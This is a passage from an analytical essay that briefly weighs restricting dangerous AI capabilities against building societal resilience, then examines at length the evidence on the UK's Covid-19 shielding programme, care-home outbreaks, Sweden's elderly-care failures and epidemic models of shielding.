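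They also think that restricting models would be burdensome and not last. To keep a capability out of reach, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of restriction where they would stop. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software in a similar way, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

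The comparison with older security tools may be weak. A tool that reports a possible flaw leaves most of the work of attacking to a skilled person, but a model that can also write the attack does part of that work, so it may help unskilled attackers more than the earlier tools did. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say the earlier transition was painful, and that for a brief period 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

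### How each side answers the other

Supporters of model-wide control can reply that resilience, like focused protection, is attractive in theory but hard to deliver. It requires work by every hospital, school and small-town water supplier, and by many agencies acting together. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and at real risk, and that the US federal government is not known for competence at the tasks involved. They answer that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking. This is good advice, but hospitals could be attacked before governments improve.

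A society can recover from a stolen database, and probably from a few days without power. But no amount of preparation can absorb the harm from a pathogen that spreads faster than doctors can develop treatments, so even a leaky restriction may be worth having in that case. Resilience is also a poor answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that a sufficiently capable system would overcome whatever defences people had prepared.

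In the best reply from the resilience side, Kapoor and Narayanan call nonproliferation, their term for keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands, "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. If somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models, the protection could disappear at once, and a country that had relied on it would have weak defences everywhere else.

They also object to the power such a system creates. Because AI will not be the last dual-use technology, they expect emergency powers over companies and researchers to become permanent. Withholding the best models also gives the few firms and government agencies that can use them an advantage over everyone else, and society might get less warning of a dangerous capability than it would from a wider release.

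Advocates of a halt can partly answer this objection, because a model that nobody builds gives nobody an advantage. They would still need an authority strong enough to enforce the halt, and that authority would hold a great deal of power. Supporters of licensing can extend the rules to a developer's internal use. They can also point out that open release spreads power less evenly than it seems, since running a large model at scale takes more computing hardware than most people can afford.

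The two positions are closer on policy than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure. Their conclusion also doesn't depend on AI being an ordinary technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique of their view, argues that their policies may be right because AI is so unusual that slowing down defenders while adversaries speed up would be especially dangerous.

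There is still dispute over how long a restriction lasts compared with how long it takes to strengthen the targets. Kapoor and Narayanan think restriction can provide a few months at most. That would be very valuable if repairing the worst weaknesses takes weeks, but if it takes a decade, only a much longer restriction would make a difference. In either case, the extra time helps only if somebody uses it. Scientists had predicted Britain's second wave of Covid-19 from early in the pandemic. By autumn 2020 governments had better data, more testing and ample warning, but Hallett found that they again acted too late.

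## Were high-risk people identified and protected during Covid-19?

The argument over focused protection was partly about facts, and the United Kingdom's shielding programme came closest to testing them. It began on March 22, 2020, a day before the first national lockdown. Snooks, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the UK’s COVID-19 public health policy “Shielding”*, knew of only one similar policy abroad, in the Republic of Ireland.

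### The shielding list

Government advisers first discussed shielding on March 13, so officials had about ten days to set it up. Porter, Akbari and colleagues (2023), in *Rationale for the shielding policy for clinically vulnerable people in the UK*, interviewed 13 people who helped develop the policy, nearly all of them in Wales. The chief medical officers of the four nations agreed which conditions should count. Health service staff searched central databases for patients with those conditions, and family doctors and hospital specialists then added or removed names. Officials called the people on the list "clinically extremely vulnerable" (CEV). About 2.25 million people in England, or 4% of the population, were classed as CEV throughout 2020.

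According to *Evaluation of the shielding initiative in Wales (EVITE Immunity)* (Evans, Akbari and colleagues, 2022), the letters told these people not to go out at all for 12 weeks, to avoid being in the same room as anyone else at home, and to eat separately. People on the list could get food parcels, home delivery of medicines, priority for supermarket deliveries, and sick pay if they could not work from home. Shielding cost £308 million across the UK in its first four months. Compliance was voluntary. The advice was paused from the summer of 2020, later resumed, and ended in the spring of 2021.

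Officials classed a much larger group, including most people aged 70 or over, as at moderate risk. These people received no such letter, only advice to follow the general rules with particular care. One policy maker told Porter and colleagues that the list "didn't reflect the spectrum of risk", because it led to severe advice for some people and none for the rest.

### Most of the people who died were not on the list

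Jani, Ho and colleagues (2021) measured how much this mattered in the first wave in *Comparison of COVID-19 outcomes among shielded and non-shielded populations*. They linked family doctor, laboratory and hospital records with death certificates for all 1.3 million people registered with a family doctor in Greater Glasgow and Clyde, in the West of Scotland, from March to May 2020. The table gives their counts, with shares and rates calculated from them. The last row overlaps with the first two.

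| Group | People | Share of population | Covid-19 deaths | Share of deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to shield | 26,747 | 2.0% | 140 | 13.6% | 0.52% |
| Moderate risk, not told to shield | 353,085 | 26.8% | 803 | 78.2% | 0.23% |
| Low risk | 935,239 | 71.1% | 84 | 8.2% | 0.01% |
| Everyone aged 70 or over | 139,568 | 10.6% | 878 | 85.5% | 0.63% |

Jani and colleagues themselves report slightly different shares, 13.22% for the shielded group and 75.30% for the moderate-risk group. These are attributable fractions, the share of all deaths that would not have happened if the group had died at the same rate as low-risk people. By either measure, perfectly protecting everyone on the list would have prevented about one death in seven.

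The shielding list was highly targeted in one sense, since the people on it were 2% of the population but accounted for nearly 14% of the deaths. Perfect shielding would have given a Targetedness Ratio of almost 7. But the ratio does not measure how much harm falls outside the targeted group, so a control can have a high ratio and still miss most of the harm.

Jani and colleagues calculated that preventing at least 80% of deaths would have meant shielding 28.8% of the population, nearly everyone in the two highest-risk groups. They doubted the public would accept this, and concluded that shielding was best used to protect individuals alongside measures for the whole population.

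The figure of 28.8% may be too pessimistic. It comes from attributable fractions, a method that divides responsibility for deaths among age and various illnesses, and that attributes only about half of the deaths to age. In the raw counts, people aged 70 or over made up under 11% of the population but over 85% of the deaths. They were also more likely to die than people on the shielding list. Sending letters to everyone aged 70 or over would have reached about five times as many people as the actual letters did, and about six times as many of those who died.

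But reaching people did not necessarily protect them. Jani and colleagues suspected that infections in care homes partly explained why older people caught the virus so often, and a letter telling care home residents to stay at home would not have helped them.

The conditions on the list were reasonably well chosen. *Relation of severe COVID-19 in Scotland to transmission-related factors and risk conditions* (McKeigue, McAllister and colleagues, 2021) compared each person in Scotland who had Covid-19 with up to ten others of the same age and sex at the same doctor's practice. The study, called REACT-SCOT, covered the year to February 2021, and its main comparisons left out care home residents. The rate of severe Covid-19, defined as entering critical care or dying, was 6.3 times as high for people eligible for shielding as for people with no listed condition. It was 3.2 times as high for people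 with moderate-risk conditions and 13 times as high for organ transplant recipients.

Among people of the same age, those on the list were at higher risk. But about 78% of severe cases outside care homes were in people who were not eligible for the list.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in March 2026, found that officials had wrongly advised some people to shield and had failed to advise others who should have been told to. Clinically Vulnerable Families, a group that gave evidence to the Inquiry, quoted a patient in its opening statement who needed about three weeks and many emails to get onto the shielding list despite having a clear reason to be on it (CVF, 2024). A local government official told Porter and colleagues that many family doctors had not realised what adding or removing a name meant for a patient's job or food deliveries. Another said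 that the first data sent to councils seemed to contain only health service numbers, with no names.

The Inquiry recommends better data so that officials can find the people at highest risk more easily. That would reduce such mistakes, but it would have made little difference in Glasgow unless the criteria had also changed, because a list based on perfect records would still have left out most people over 70.

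### Why the death rates do not settle whether shielding worked

In the Glasgow study, people told to shield were about 58 times as likely to die of Covid-19 as low-risk people, and 8 times as likely to have a confirmed infection. Jani and colleagues wrote that shielding had not been as successful as hoped, though these figures alone may not show that it failed.

But doctors put people on the list because they expected them to die more often. Suppose a group is 20 times as likely as everyone else to die once infected, and shielding halves its infections. Its members will still die at 10 times the rate of everyone else, although the policy has saved half of those who would have died. Age also skewed the Glasgow comparison, because everyone aged 70 or over was in a higher-risk group, so the low-risk group contained only younger people. The higher rate of confirmed infection is hard to interpret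 too, since people on the list were nearly ten times as likely to have been tested.

The number that matters is how many people on the list would have died without shielding. Nobody could observe this, so researchers have tried to estimate it in several ways.

McKeigue and colleagues used timing to test whether Scotland's shielding letters gave extra protection. If they did, the gap in severe illness between people eligible for shielding and people without risk conditions should have narrowed within about two weeks of the first batch, which was sent on April 3, 2020 and included most of the people at greatest risk. Instead it widened, from 5.2 times around April 1 to 8.9 times around May 1. Severe cases were falling in both groups, but started falling later among those eligible for shielding.

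This is evidence against a large effect, but it is not conclusive. Lockdown had begun 11 days before the first letters, and many people who knew they were vulnerable had probably become careful before that, so the letters had little room to change behaviour. The widening gap also does not show that the letters did harm, because lockdown may have cut infections faster among healthy people, who had less reason to go into hospitals where the virus was spreading. McKeigue and colleagues accepted that people on the list might have done worse without the advice and support.

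### The Welsh comparison

Researchers at Swansea University, led by Helen Snooks, first compared shielded people with everyone else in Wales. Snooks told Medical Xpress (2023) that the results showed no evidence of fewer infections among shielded people after a year. For a closer comparison, the 2025 study matched 123,293 shielded people with 120,997 people who had not received a letter but were the same sex, were of similar age, and had made similar use of emergency and critical care in the previous year.

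Over the following year, 6.1% of the shielded people and 6.2% of the matched group tested positive. Covid-19 killed 1.1% of the shielded people and 0.8% of the others. Snooks and colleagues found no evidence that shielding prevented infections or deaths.

The infection result is the stronger of the two, since a programme meant to keep people away from the virus should have reduced infections. But more of the shielded people took a test (38.6% against 32.9%), so their true infection rate could have been somewhat lower than the matched group's even though the confirmed rates were equal. The odds of testing positive were also 7% lower than in the matched group for shielded people with severe respiratory conditions and 9% lower for those on immunosuppressive therapy, two of the largest subgroups. These differences are small, but unlikely to be due to chance alone.

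In a survey in early 2022, 86% of respondents from the matched group said they had strictly avoided contact at the start of the pandemic, against 91% of shielded respondents. Far fewer of the matched group had stopped going out for shopping, leisure or travel (28% against 60%). Only about a third of the people surveyed replied, and they were recalling events from almost two years earlier. But if most of the matched group were already isolating to some degree, the study measured the effect of the letter and the support, not of isolation.

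The result for deaths is much harder to interpret. Matching the groups by past use of emergency care did not make them equally healthy. Doctors' records classed 58% of the matched group as fit, but only 42% of the shielded group. Shielded people were about twice as likely as the matched group to die of any cause, and about 1.4 times as likely to die of Covid-19. If frailty had raised the risk of dying from Covid-19 as much as the risk of dying from other causes, the gap in Covid-19 deaths should have been wider, so shielding may have prevented some of them. But cancer and its treatment could produce the same pattern, because they cause many deaths unrelated to the virus.

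Snooks and colleagues also describe two English studies that gave mixed results. The first matched 77,360 shielded patients with as many similar people. The shielded patients' death rate was about half that of the others for the first 12 weeks, about 50% higher for the next nine weeks, and higher still after shielding ended. In the second study, from Liverpool, people on the shielding list were 55% more likely to die over the whole period, but their risk rose less than other people's when infections surged. The Liverpool researchers estimated that shielding cut the risk of death during those waves by about a third, with a larger benefit in affluent areas. These results are roughly what we would expect if shielding partly protected a frail group.

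One clear benefit, which did not depend on isolation, was that the health service already knew whom to call first when vaccines arrived. Within the first year of the pandemic, 90% of eligible shielded people had received a dose, against 71% of the matched group.

Snooks, Porter and Kingston (2024), in *Emergency Prehospital Care and Shielding*, reviewed this evidence for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. They found no overall reduction in infections, except among people with rheumatoid arthritis. They concluded that shielding "did not have the protective effect that was hoped for", but could not rule out that more people would have died without it. Snooks had led the Welsh studies, so the review was not an independent check on them.

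### The case that shielding saved lives

A much more favourable estimate of shielding's effect appeared in May 2026, too late for the Inquiry's report on healthcare. *The impact of shielding on COVID-19 hospitalisations and deaths during 2020* (Filipe, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2026) used the health records of 24 million patients, about 42% of England's population. It argued that earlier studies could not separate the risk of catching the virus from the risk of becoming seriously ill with it. A group can have many deaths because its members are often exposed to the virus or because infection is so dangerous for them, and shielding can change only their exposure.

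To separate the two, they modelled how the virus spread between nine age groups, each divided into people who shielded and people who did not. They took each group's daily contacts from a survey that asked people every two weeks whom they had met face to face, then adjusted the model until it roughly reproduced the recorded weekly hospital admissions and deaths. Its estimates of how many people had the virus at any time also agreed well with a national testing survey that they had not used to build it.

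Finally, they ran the model again with lockdown and everything else unchanged, except that people on the list had as many contacts as other people their age. They estimated from the difference between the two runs that shielding had prevented about 2,800 deaths among people on the list by December 1, 2020, or 23%, with a plausible range of 2,300 to 3,500. Among everyone in England outside care homes, it had prevented about 4,500 deaths, or 13%. The other 1,700 deaths were prevented because people who shielded caught the virus less and so passed it on less. On these figures, the programme prevented one death for about every 500 people asked to isolate.

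The estimate depends on the survey of contacts, which did not ask whether people were on the shielding list. Filipe and colleagues instead used people who considered themselves at high risk, who were 7.9% of those surveyed, while 4.2% of patients were on the list. The estimate is too low if people on the list were more careful than this group, and too high if many people on the list would have isolated without being told to, as the Welsh survey suggests. Filipe and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and report that their results are sensitive to the number of contacts.

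They also assumed that everyone on the list shielded. An official survey in England offers some support, since nearly 90% of CEV people were isolating or receiving no visitors during the first lockdown. But in a Scottish survey that Jani and colleagues cite, only 41% of those advised to shield said they had followed the guidance stringently, and 21% said they were unable to.

The model also tended to underestimate deaths. Its central estimate for England was about 27,000, compared with about 41,000 inferred from the records, although its very wide uncertainty range included the higher number. I therefore put more weight on the percentages than on the counts.

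This study can be reconciled with the Welsh one. Filipe and colleagues estimated how many more people would have died if those on the list had mixed as much as others of their age. Snooks and colleagues compared people who received letters with people of similar age and medical history who did not, most of whom were being careful anyway. Isolation may therefore have worked fairly well even if the letters did little to increase it. The Welsh figures are still some evidence against this reading, because people who received letters reported going out less yet tested positive about as often as those who did not. Infections caught in hospital may explain part of this, and a survey of everyday contacts would probably miss many of them.

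All of these studies measured the effect of adding shielding to a lockdown, so they do not show how well shielding would have worked if everyone else had been living normally, as the Great Barrington Declaration proposed. People on the shielding list would then have gained more by avoiding contact, but any unavoidable contact would have been far more dangerous.

### Older people in 36 countries

Countries without a list like the UK's could have protected high-risk people in other ways. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor, proposed a measure of "precision shielding" that applies to any country. It divides the share of high-risk people who have caught the virus by the share of low-risk people who have. A ratio of 1 means the two groups caught it equally often, and 0.5 means high-risk people caught it half as often.

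This ratio makes it possible to estimate how many deaths protection prevented. Suppose that older people would account for a share *G* of all deaths if everyone were equally likely to catch the virus. If the infection rate among younger people stays the same, a shielding ratio of *S* prevents this share of all deaths:

*G* × (1 − *S*)

If older people would account for 80% of deaths and the ratio is 0.4, this comes to 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%.

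*Differential COVID-19 infection rates in children, adults, and elderly* (Axfors, Pezzullo, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2023) applied this measure to 38 national antibody surveys from 36 countries. All the surveys finished sampling by the end of February 2021, before vaccines could have much effect. Thirty-six of them gave results for older people, usually those over 60 or 65. The median ratio was 0.95, or 0.90 using the surveys' figures adjusted for problems such as imperfect tests. In a typical country, older people had caught the virus almost as often as younger adults.

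Results varied widely around this median. Older people had clearly lower infection rates than younger ones in 12 surveys and clearly higher rates in 6. In the Maldives, 31% of older people had antibodies, compared with 15% of younger adults. The five surveys that showed strong protection, with a ratio below 0.4, were all in high-income countries. The median ratio was 0.85 in high-income countries and 1.02 elsewhere.

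Axfors and colleagues concluded that precision shielding was feasible in several rich countries but that most countries had not achieved it. The table below shows a pattern in their results that they do not discuss. It compares the five surveys that found strong protection, and the English survey, with all the surveys of older people in which more than 20% of younger adults had caught the virus. It uses adjusted figures where they exist.

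| Survey | Younger people infected | Older people infected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.32 |
| Canada | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.33 |
| United States (one of two) | 5.5% | 1.9% | 0.35 |
| Slovenia | 5.6% | 2.1% | 0.38 |
| France (one of two) | 6.8% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| England | 6.8% | 3.2% | 0.47 |
| India | 24.0% | 26.0% | 1.08 |
| Mexico | 27.9% | 18.6% | 0.67 |
| Senegal | 32.1% | 25.1% | 0.78 |
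| Jordan | 33.8% | 34.5% | 1.02 |
| Czech Republic | 43.7% | 41.6% | 0.95 |

Older people were well protected only where few people of any age had caught the virus, but the Declaration's plan required it to spread widely among the young. Of the countries where it had spread widely, Mexico had the best result, with older people about a third less likely than younger people to have had it. This does not prove that protection fails when the virus is widespread, because four of the five countries with high infection rates were poorer, and their older people may have been more likely to live with younger relatives. But the fifth, the Czech Republic, is a high-income country, and its older people had almost no protection.

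The individual ratios are uncertain. The ratio was about 0.65 in a second French survey and about 0.85 in a second American one. The surveys took place at different times, so part of the difference could be real. Nobody knows what the ratio would have been without restrictions. Older people often catch influenza less than younger people do, perhaps because they go out less, so a ratio of 0.9 may reflect ordinary habits rather than special protection.

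National antibody surveys also leave out nursing homes, where infection was much more common than in the community. Axfors and colleagues point out that the countries with the best ratios failed to protect nursing home residents, many of whom died.

In England's survey of June and July 2020, people over 65 who lived in the community had been about half as likely as younger people to catch the virus (a ratio of 0.47). Most of them had never been on the shielding list, and lockdown, retirement and their own caution seem to have protected them without it.

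### What each side can fairly claim

Supporters of focused protection can say that no government tried their plan. The UK's list left out most older people, the Declaration's main concern, and the people on it received only food, medicine and sick pay. Axfors and colleagues say it is unclear whether countries failed to protect older people because the task was too difficult or because they hardly tried. Evidence from Canada, Germany and Slovenia also makes it hard to argue that older people will always catch a virus as often as everyone else.

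Critics can reply that these successes took place while the whole population was under restrictions, and that older people did better than younger ones partly because there was less virus around. The most favourable national estimate is that shielding prevented about a quarter of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred among people on the list. That estimate comes from a rich country with a national health service and unusually complete medical records, and a lockdown was helping at the time. To replace the lockdown, shielding would have had to work far better than this, for a group several times as large, with much more infection around them.

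On the evidence so far, I think critics have the stronger case against replacing general restrictions with targeted protection, but supporters are right that governments could have done much more to protect older people while keeping those restrictions. The 2020 evidence is weakest on care homes because the main studies of how well protection worked excluded their residents. The Declaration's most detailed proposals were for nursing homes, and a country could have adopted all of them without lifting restrictions on anyone else.

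## Why protection leaked, and how small leaks became large harms

Few people on the shielding list could avoid the virus completely, because that required living alone, staying away from work and needing no care. Smith, Yates and Ashby (2022), in *Critical weaknesses in shielding strategies for COVID-19*, cite official surveys of England in which 74% of clinically extremely vulnerable people lived with someone else and 15% lived with a child under 16. The shielding letters advised people to keep apart from others in their household for months, which a couple in a small flat could hardly do.

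### Homes, jobs and hospitals

The danger from a shared home probably depended on what the rest of the household was doing. *Association between living with children and outcomes from covid-19*, a study of 12 million adults in England, found no extra risk for over-65s living with children in the first wave, when most pupils were at home. In the second wave, after schools had reopened, over-65s living with children were more likely to have a recorded infection, and those living with children aged 0 to 11 and 12 to 18 were 44% more likely to die of Covid-19. The evidence on deaths is fairly weak, since the plausible range for that increase is 5% to 97% and the study found no matching rise in hospital admissions.

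Almost a third of the people on the list had also been working before the advice to shield arrived, according to the Office for National Statistics. Between mid-May and mid-July 2020, only 58% to 63% of clinically extremely vulnerable people in England avoided contact completely, a stricter test than the one nearly 90% of them met during the first lockdown. Many of the others may have had just one regular contact, such as a partner or a carer, but that is enough to expose them if that person catches the virus.

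Hospitals were harder to avoid than shops because the list included transplant recipients and people in treatment for cancer, who needed hospital appointments and overnight stays more than almost anyone.

The virus could also reach vulnerable people in care homes when hospitals sent patients there to clear beds. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Care Sector (Module 6) Report* (2026) examined these transfers. Early guidance in England, Wales and Northern Ireland did not advise homes to isolate the patients, according to EconoTimes' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Finds Isolation Gap in Care Home Transfers* (2026). UK care homes recorded more than 43,000 deaths involving Covid-19 between March 2020 and July 2022. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) reports that the Inquiry rejected the claim by Matt Hancock, then health secretary, that the government had put a "protective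 ring" around care homes.

### How the virus got into care homes

A care home can be hard to protect even though it has a front door and a list of residents. Most homes in Geneva had stopped or strongly limited visits during the first wave, so the staff were the main people still going in and out. *Association between SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in Nursing Home Staff...* (Wisniak, Menon and colleagues, 2021) reported antibodies in 14.4% of 1,071 workers tested at 25 of these homes. The homes had detected five infections among all their staff, or 0.16%. The true rate was about 90 times the detected rate, compared with about ten times in Geneva's general population. At the time, the canton tested only staff and residents who had symptoms.

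Each additional percentage point of a home's staff with antibodies to the virus was associated with a 12% higher death rate among residents. Some of these workers must have caught the virus from residents, so the figure overstates what staff brought in. Only about a third of employees took part in the study. Still, with visitors mostly gone, staff probably brought the virus into many of these homes.

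Nursing home staff were often infected outside work. Akinbami, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Seropositivity among Healthcare Personnel*, tested almost 10,000 health workers in Rhode Island in the summer of 2020. They found antibodies in 13.1% of nursing home staff and 3.1% of hospital staff. Among the nursing home staff, 54% of those who had lived with an infected person had antibodies, compared with 11% of the rest.

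Some workers could also carry the virus between sites, though few in Geneva or Rhode Island seem to have worked at more than one. About 25 of the roughly 1,100 workers in the Geneva study had jobs in more than one nursing home, and 2% of the nursing home staff in Rhode Island also worked in a hospital. Even a few such workers can link homes that would otherwise have had separate outbreaks, or none.

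The Great Barrington Declaration proposed staffing nursing homes with people who were already immune. In Geneva, about one worker in seven was immune, and the homes that had kept the virus out had the fewest immune staff because hardly anyone there had caught it. The Declaration's other proposal, frequent testing of everyone else, was more practical and would have found many of the infections that Geneva missed.

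Residents could not make up for gaps in these precautions by keeping their distance, because they needed help to wash, dress and eat. Janssens, Heytens and colleagues tested residents and staff in 20 Belgian homes for *Exploratory study of risk factors related to SARS-CoV-2 prevalence in nursing homes* (2023). The share with antibodies ranged from 0% to 45%. It was higher in homes where more residents had dementia and where masks and face protection had been scarce. Homes without enough testing capacity also had more infections, but this link became uncertain after adjustment for other factors. Twenty homes are too few to show which precautions mattered most.

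### Sweden's attempt to protect older people

Sweden came closer than most countries to the policy that the Declaration's supporters wanted. It put few restrictions on the general population and tried to protect older people in particular. The government set up the Corona Commission to review the results. When the commission published its *Summary of SOU 2020:80 Elderly care during the pandemic* in December 2020, more than 7,000 people in Sweden had died of Covid-19, almost 90% of them aged 70 or over. Half had lived in residential care, and just under 30% had received help at home.

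The Commission thought the most likely main cause of the outbreaks in residential care was the overall spread of the virus in Swedish society. After that, it blamed weaknesses that governments had known about for years. Sweden's 21 regions provided doctors, while its 290 municipalities ran most elderly care and in principle could not employ doctors. Homes relied heavily on staff with zero-hours contracts, and few staff had medical training. It was also unclear whether the law allowed homes to take some necessary measures, such as caring for infected residents separately with dedicated staff.

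Help came late as well. National agencies saw the risk of a shortage of protective equipment in early February, but the National Board of Health and Welfare did not start surveying what municipalities needed until early April, when the virus was already in the homes. A national ban on visits began on April 1, and a strategy for wider testing followed on April 17. The Commission said that even with few tests available, homes should have tested every new resident and everyone returning from hospital.

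The Commission considered the visiting ban reasonable but overdue. It also noted that international studies had not found such bans to be very effective, which is plausible if staff brought in much of the virus. Because of the ban, many residents died without a relative beside them, which the Commission called unacceptable. In Britain, according to Marsden, the Inquiry found that visiting restrictions did "immense" harm.

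The Corona Commission supported Sweden's aim of protecting older people but concluded that "this part of the strategy has failed" so far. Supporters of focused protection can point out that most of the faults it listed were fixable, and that Sweden's neighbours did better. The Los Angeles Times' *Commission says Sweden failed to protect elderly during COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) reported that Norway, Finland and Denmark had much lower death tolls, and that the Commission thought they had paid more attention to elderly care. But if the Commission was right about the main cause, a smaller epidemic outside the care homes would have helped more than better-run homes. The Commission admitted that it did not yet have the evidence to say how much each cause had contributed.

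### How one-fifth of the contacts led to two-fifths of the infections

Smith and colleagues used a model to estimate how much harm leaks like these would have done if everyone else had lived normally. The model simulated a city of one million people, 7% of them at high risk. About a tenth of the high-risk people lived in 192 care homes. Infection killed 5% of high-risk people and 0.1% of everyone else, and survivors were immune for life. At the start, when nobody was immune, each infected person infected three others on average. Shielding began at once and ended when new cases fell below 60 per 100,000 people a week.

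With no shielding, the epidemic killed 415 people per 100,000, which would be about 231,000 deaths in England. With perfect shielding, in which high-risk people had no contact with anybody, it killed 88 per 100,000. When shielding was 80% effective, so that high-risk people kept about a fifth of their usual contacts, it killed 222 per 100,000.

These results are easy to check by hand. In a simple epidemic where each infected person initially infects three others, the share of people who eventually catch the virus, *z*, satisfies this equation:

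*z* = 1 − exp(−3*z*)

The solution is about 0.94. The equation works because, over the whole epidemic, an unprotected person has an average of 3 × 0.94 = 2.8 encounters close enough to pass on the virus. If these happen at random, the chance of escaping all of them is exp(−2.8), or about 6%, so about 94% of unprotected people catch it.

Every 100,000 people in the city include 7,000 at high risk and 93,000 at low risk. The deaths are therefore:

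- 7,000 × 0.94 × 5% = 329 high-risk people
- 93,000 × 0.94 × 0.1% = 87 low-risk people

The total is 416, almost exactly the model's figure. Perfect shielding removes the 329 deaths and leaves the 87.

Now suppose that high-risk people keep a fraction *k* of their usual contacts while low-risk people live as before. Their chance of infection becomes:

1 − exp(−*k* × 3 × 0.94)

With *k* = 0.2, this is 43%, compared with about 19% if infections had fallen to a fifth of the original 94%. They fall less than that because people can catch the virus only once in this model. An unprotected person has 2.8 risky encounters on average but needs only one to become infected, so at first shielding mostly removes encounters that would have made no difference. The table applies the formula to other levels of protection, counting 87 low-risk deaths in each row.

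| Usual contacts that high-risk people keep | Risky encounters per person | High-risk people who catch the virus | Total deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.8 | 94% | 416 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 76% | 352 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 43% | 238 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 25% | 173 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 13% | 133 |
| None | 0 | 0% | 87 |

Halving contacts lowers the risk of infection by only a fifth, though it is a great sacrifice for a lonely person. The last few contacts matter most, and they tend to be the ones people can't give up, such as a husband or a nurse. The same arithmetic applies to an attacker who repeatedly tries to get past an AI safeguard.

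For shielding that is 80% effective, the hand calculation gives 238 deaths and the model gives 222. The difference comes from care homes. The deaths listed for each group in the 2021 preprint of *Critical weaknesses in shielding strategies for COVID-19* imply that about 42% of high-risk people in the community caught the virus, close to the 43% from the formula, but only 12% of care home residents did.

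This is almost certainly too optimistic. In the model, residents have contact only with other residents of the same home and with the general community. There is no separate group of staff who go from room to room, and shielding also cuts contacts inside the home by 80%. The homes in Geneva and Belgium could not have cut contact between residents and carers by nearly that much.

However, the formula assumes that leaks are spread evenly, which makes them as damaging as possible. If a fifth of high-risk people kept all their contacts and the rest kept none, average contact would still be 20% of normal, but only 19% of the group would catch the virus. The English surveys suggest something in between. If 60% of high-risk people had no contact and 40% kept half of their usual contacts, about 30% would catch it, which is still 1.5 times what a simple proportion would give.

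The formula partly explains why the antibody surveys found older people well protected only where few people of any age had caught the virus. Protection prevents fewer infections when there are many surplus encounters. But this effect is too small to account for the results. In the French survey with the best ratio, older people had about a third as much exposure as younger ones. The same protection in the Czech Republic, where 44% of younger adults had been infected, would have left 17% of older people infected, but the actual figure was 42%. Older Czechs must have been exposed almost as much as everyone else, perhaps because relatives and carers are much harder to keep safe when the virus is common.

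Smith and colleagues estimated that nearly 50,000 low-risk people in England would have died even with perfect shielding. That estimate depends heavily on their assumption that infection kills 0.1% of low-risk people. Only 7% of people in their simulated city are at high risk, so many people in their sixties count as low-risk, although later estimates put the fatality rate at age 60 at about 1%. Protecting more people would reduce deaths in the unprotected group, but a larger group would have to stay isolated. Smith and colleagues also kept fatality rates fixed, even though the city ran out of intensive care beds in every scenario. With shielding 80% effective, it needed 9.5 times as many beds as it had.

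### When low-risk people are careful too

All these figures assume that low-risk people carry on normally while more than 90% of them catch the virus. In March 2020 people behaved differently. Requests for directions on Apple Maps in England fell by around 70% in the week before the first lockdown.

Caution reduces infections, but it also means fewer people become immune. Smith and colleagues ran the model again with low-risk people halving their contacts until shielding ended. The figures below are deaths per 100,000.

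| Low-risk people's behaviour | No shielding | 80% effective | Perfect shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live normally | 415 | 222 | 88 |
| Halve their contacts at first | 326 | 321 | 300 |

When low-risk people are cautious, even perfect shielding prevents only about 8% of the deaths that occur in the run without shielding, where high-risk people halve their contacts too.

This result can also be checked by hand. Under perfect shielding, the virus spreads only among low-risk people. If they have half their usual contacts, each infected person infects about 1.4 others, and the wave ends after about 51% of them, or 47% of the whole city, have caught the virus. An outbreak will shrink by itself only once two-thirds of the city is immune, because each infected person would then infect one person instead of three.

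Once shielding ends and everyone returns to normal, each infected person infects about 1.6 others, and a second wave begins. It infects about 63% of the people who have not yet caught the virus, a group that includes nearly everyone who was shielding. That adds up to 220 deaths among high-risk people and 76 among low-risk people, or 296 in total, compared with 300 in the model.

Shielding of this kind mostly postponed deaths in the model, which assumes that nobody resumes shielding when cases rise and that no vaccine arrives. According to the preprint, perfect shielding combined with halved contacts lasted about 300 days on average. Starting in March 2020, it would have lasted until the end of the year, when vaccination was starting in Britain. Vaccinating high-risk people before shielding ended would have prevented many of the deaths in the second wave. The model is therefore strong evidence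 against relying on infection to end the epidemic, but much weaker evidence against shielding people until a vaccine is ready.

*Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK* found a similar dilemma when it modelled lifting restrictions on May 7, 2020 for everyone below a certain age and keeping them for everyone else until the end of the year. Restricting everyone over 45 resulted in the fewest deaths in 2020, but a large second wave followed in 2021 because so many people were still susceptible. Restricting only the over-70s led to a large wave in 2020 and no second one. Total deaths over the two years were lowest when people over 65 were restricted. A limit of 60 led to about 138,000 deaths by the end of 2021.

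Infection passing between groups can also make shielding worse than treating everyone alike. *Shielding the vulnerable in an epidemic* (2020) compared a population in which everyone was equally careful with one in which vulnerable people were more careful and fit people less so. If the two groups never met, the population with unequal caution had fewer deaths. Once some infection passed between them, it had about 10% more, 2,347 against 2,124, because the fit people's reduced caution enlarged the epidemic by more than the vulnerable people's extra caution could offset. The example uses a slow-growing epidemic, so the size of the effect would not apply to spring 2020.

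Care homes that shield successfully have few immune residents, so a single infection from outside can start an outbreak there even after the city has reached herd immunity. In Smith and colleagues' model, deaths rose steadily when infections arrived from other cities after shielding had ended, both in the homes and among high-risk people elsewhere. Deaths also rose substantially when immunity lasted only 240 days on average.

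### A model in which shielding works

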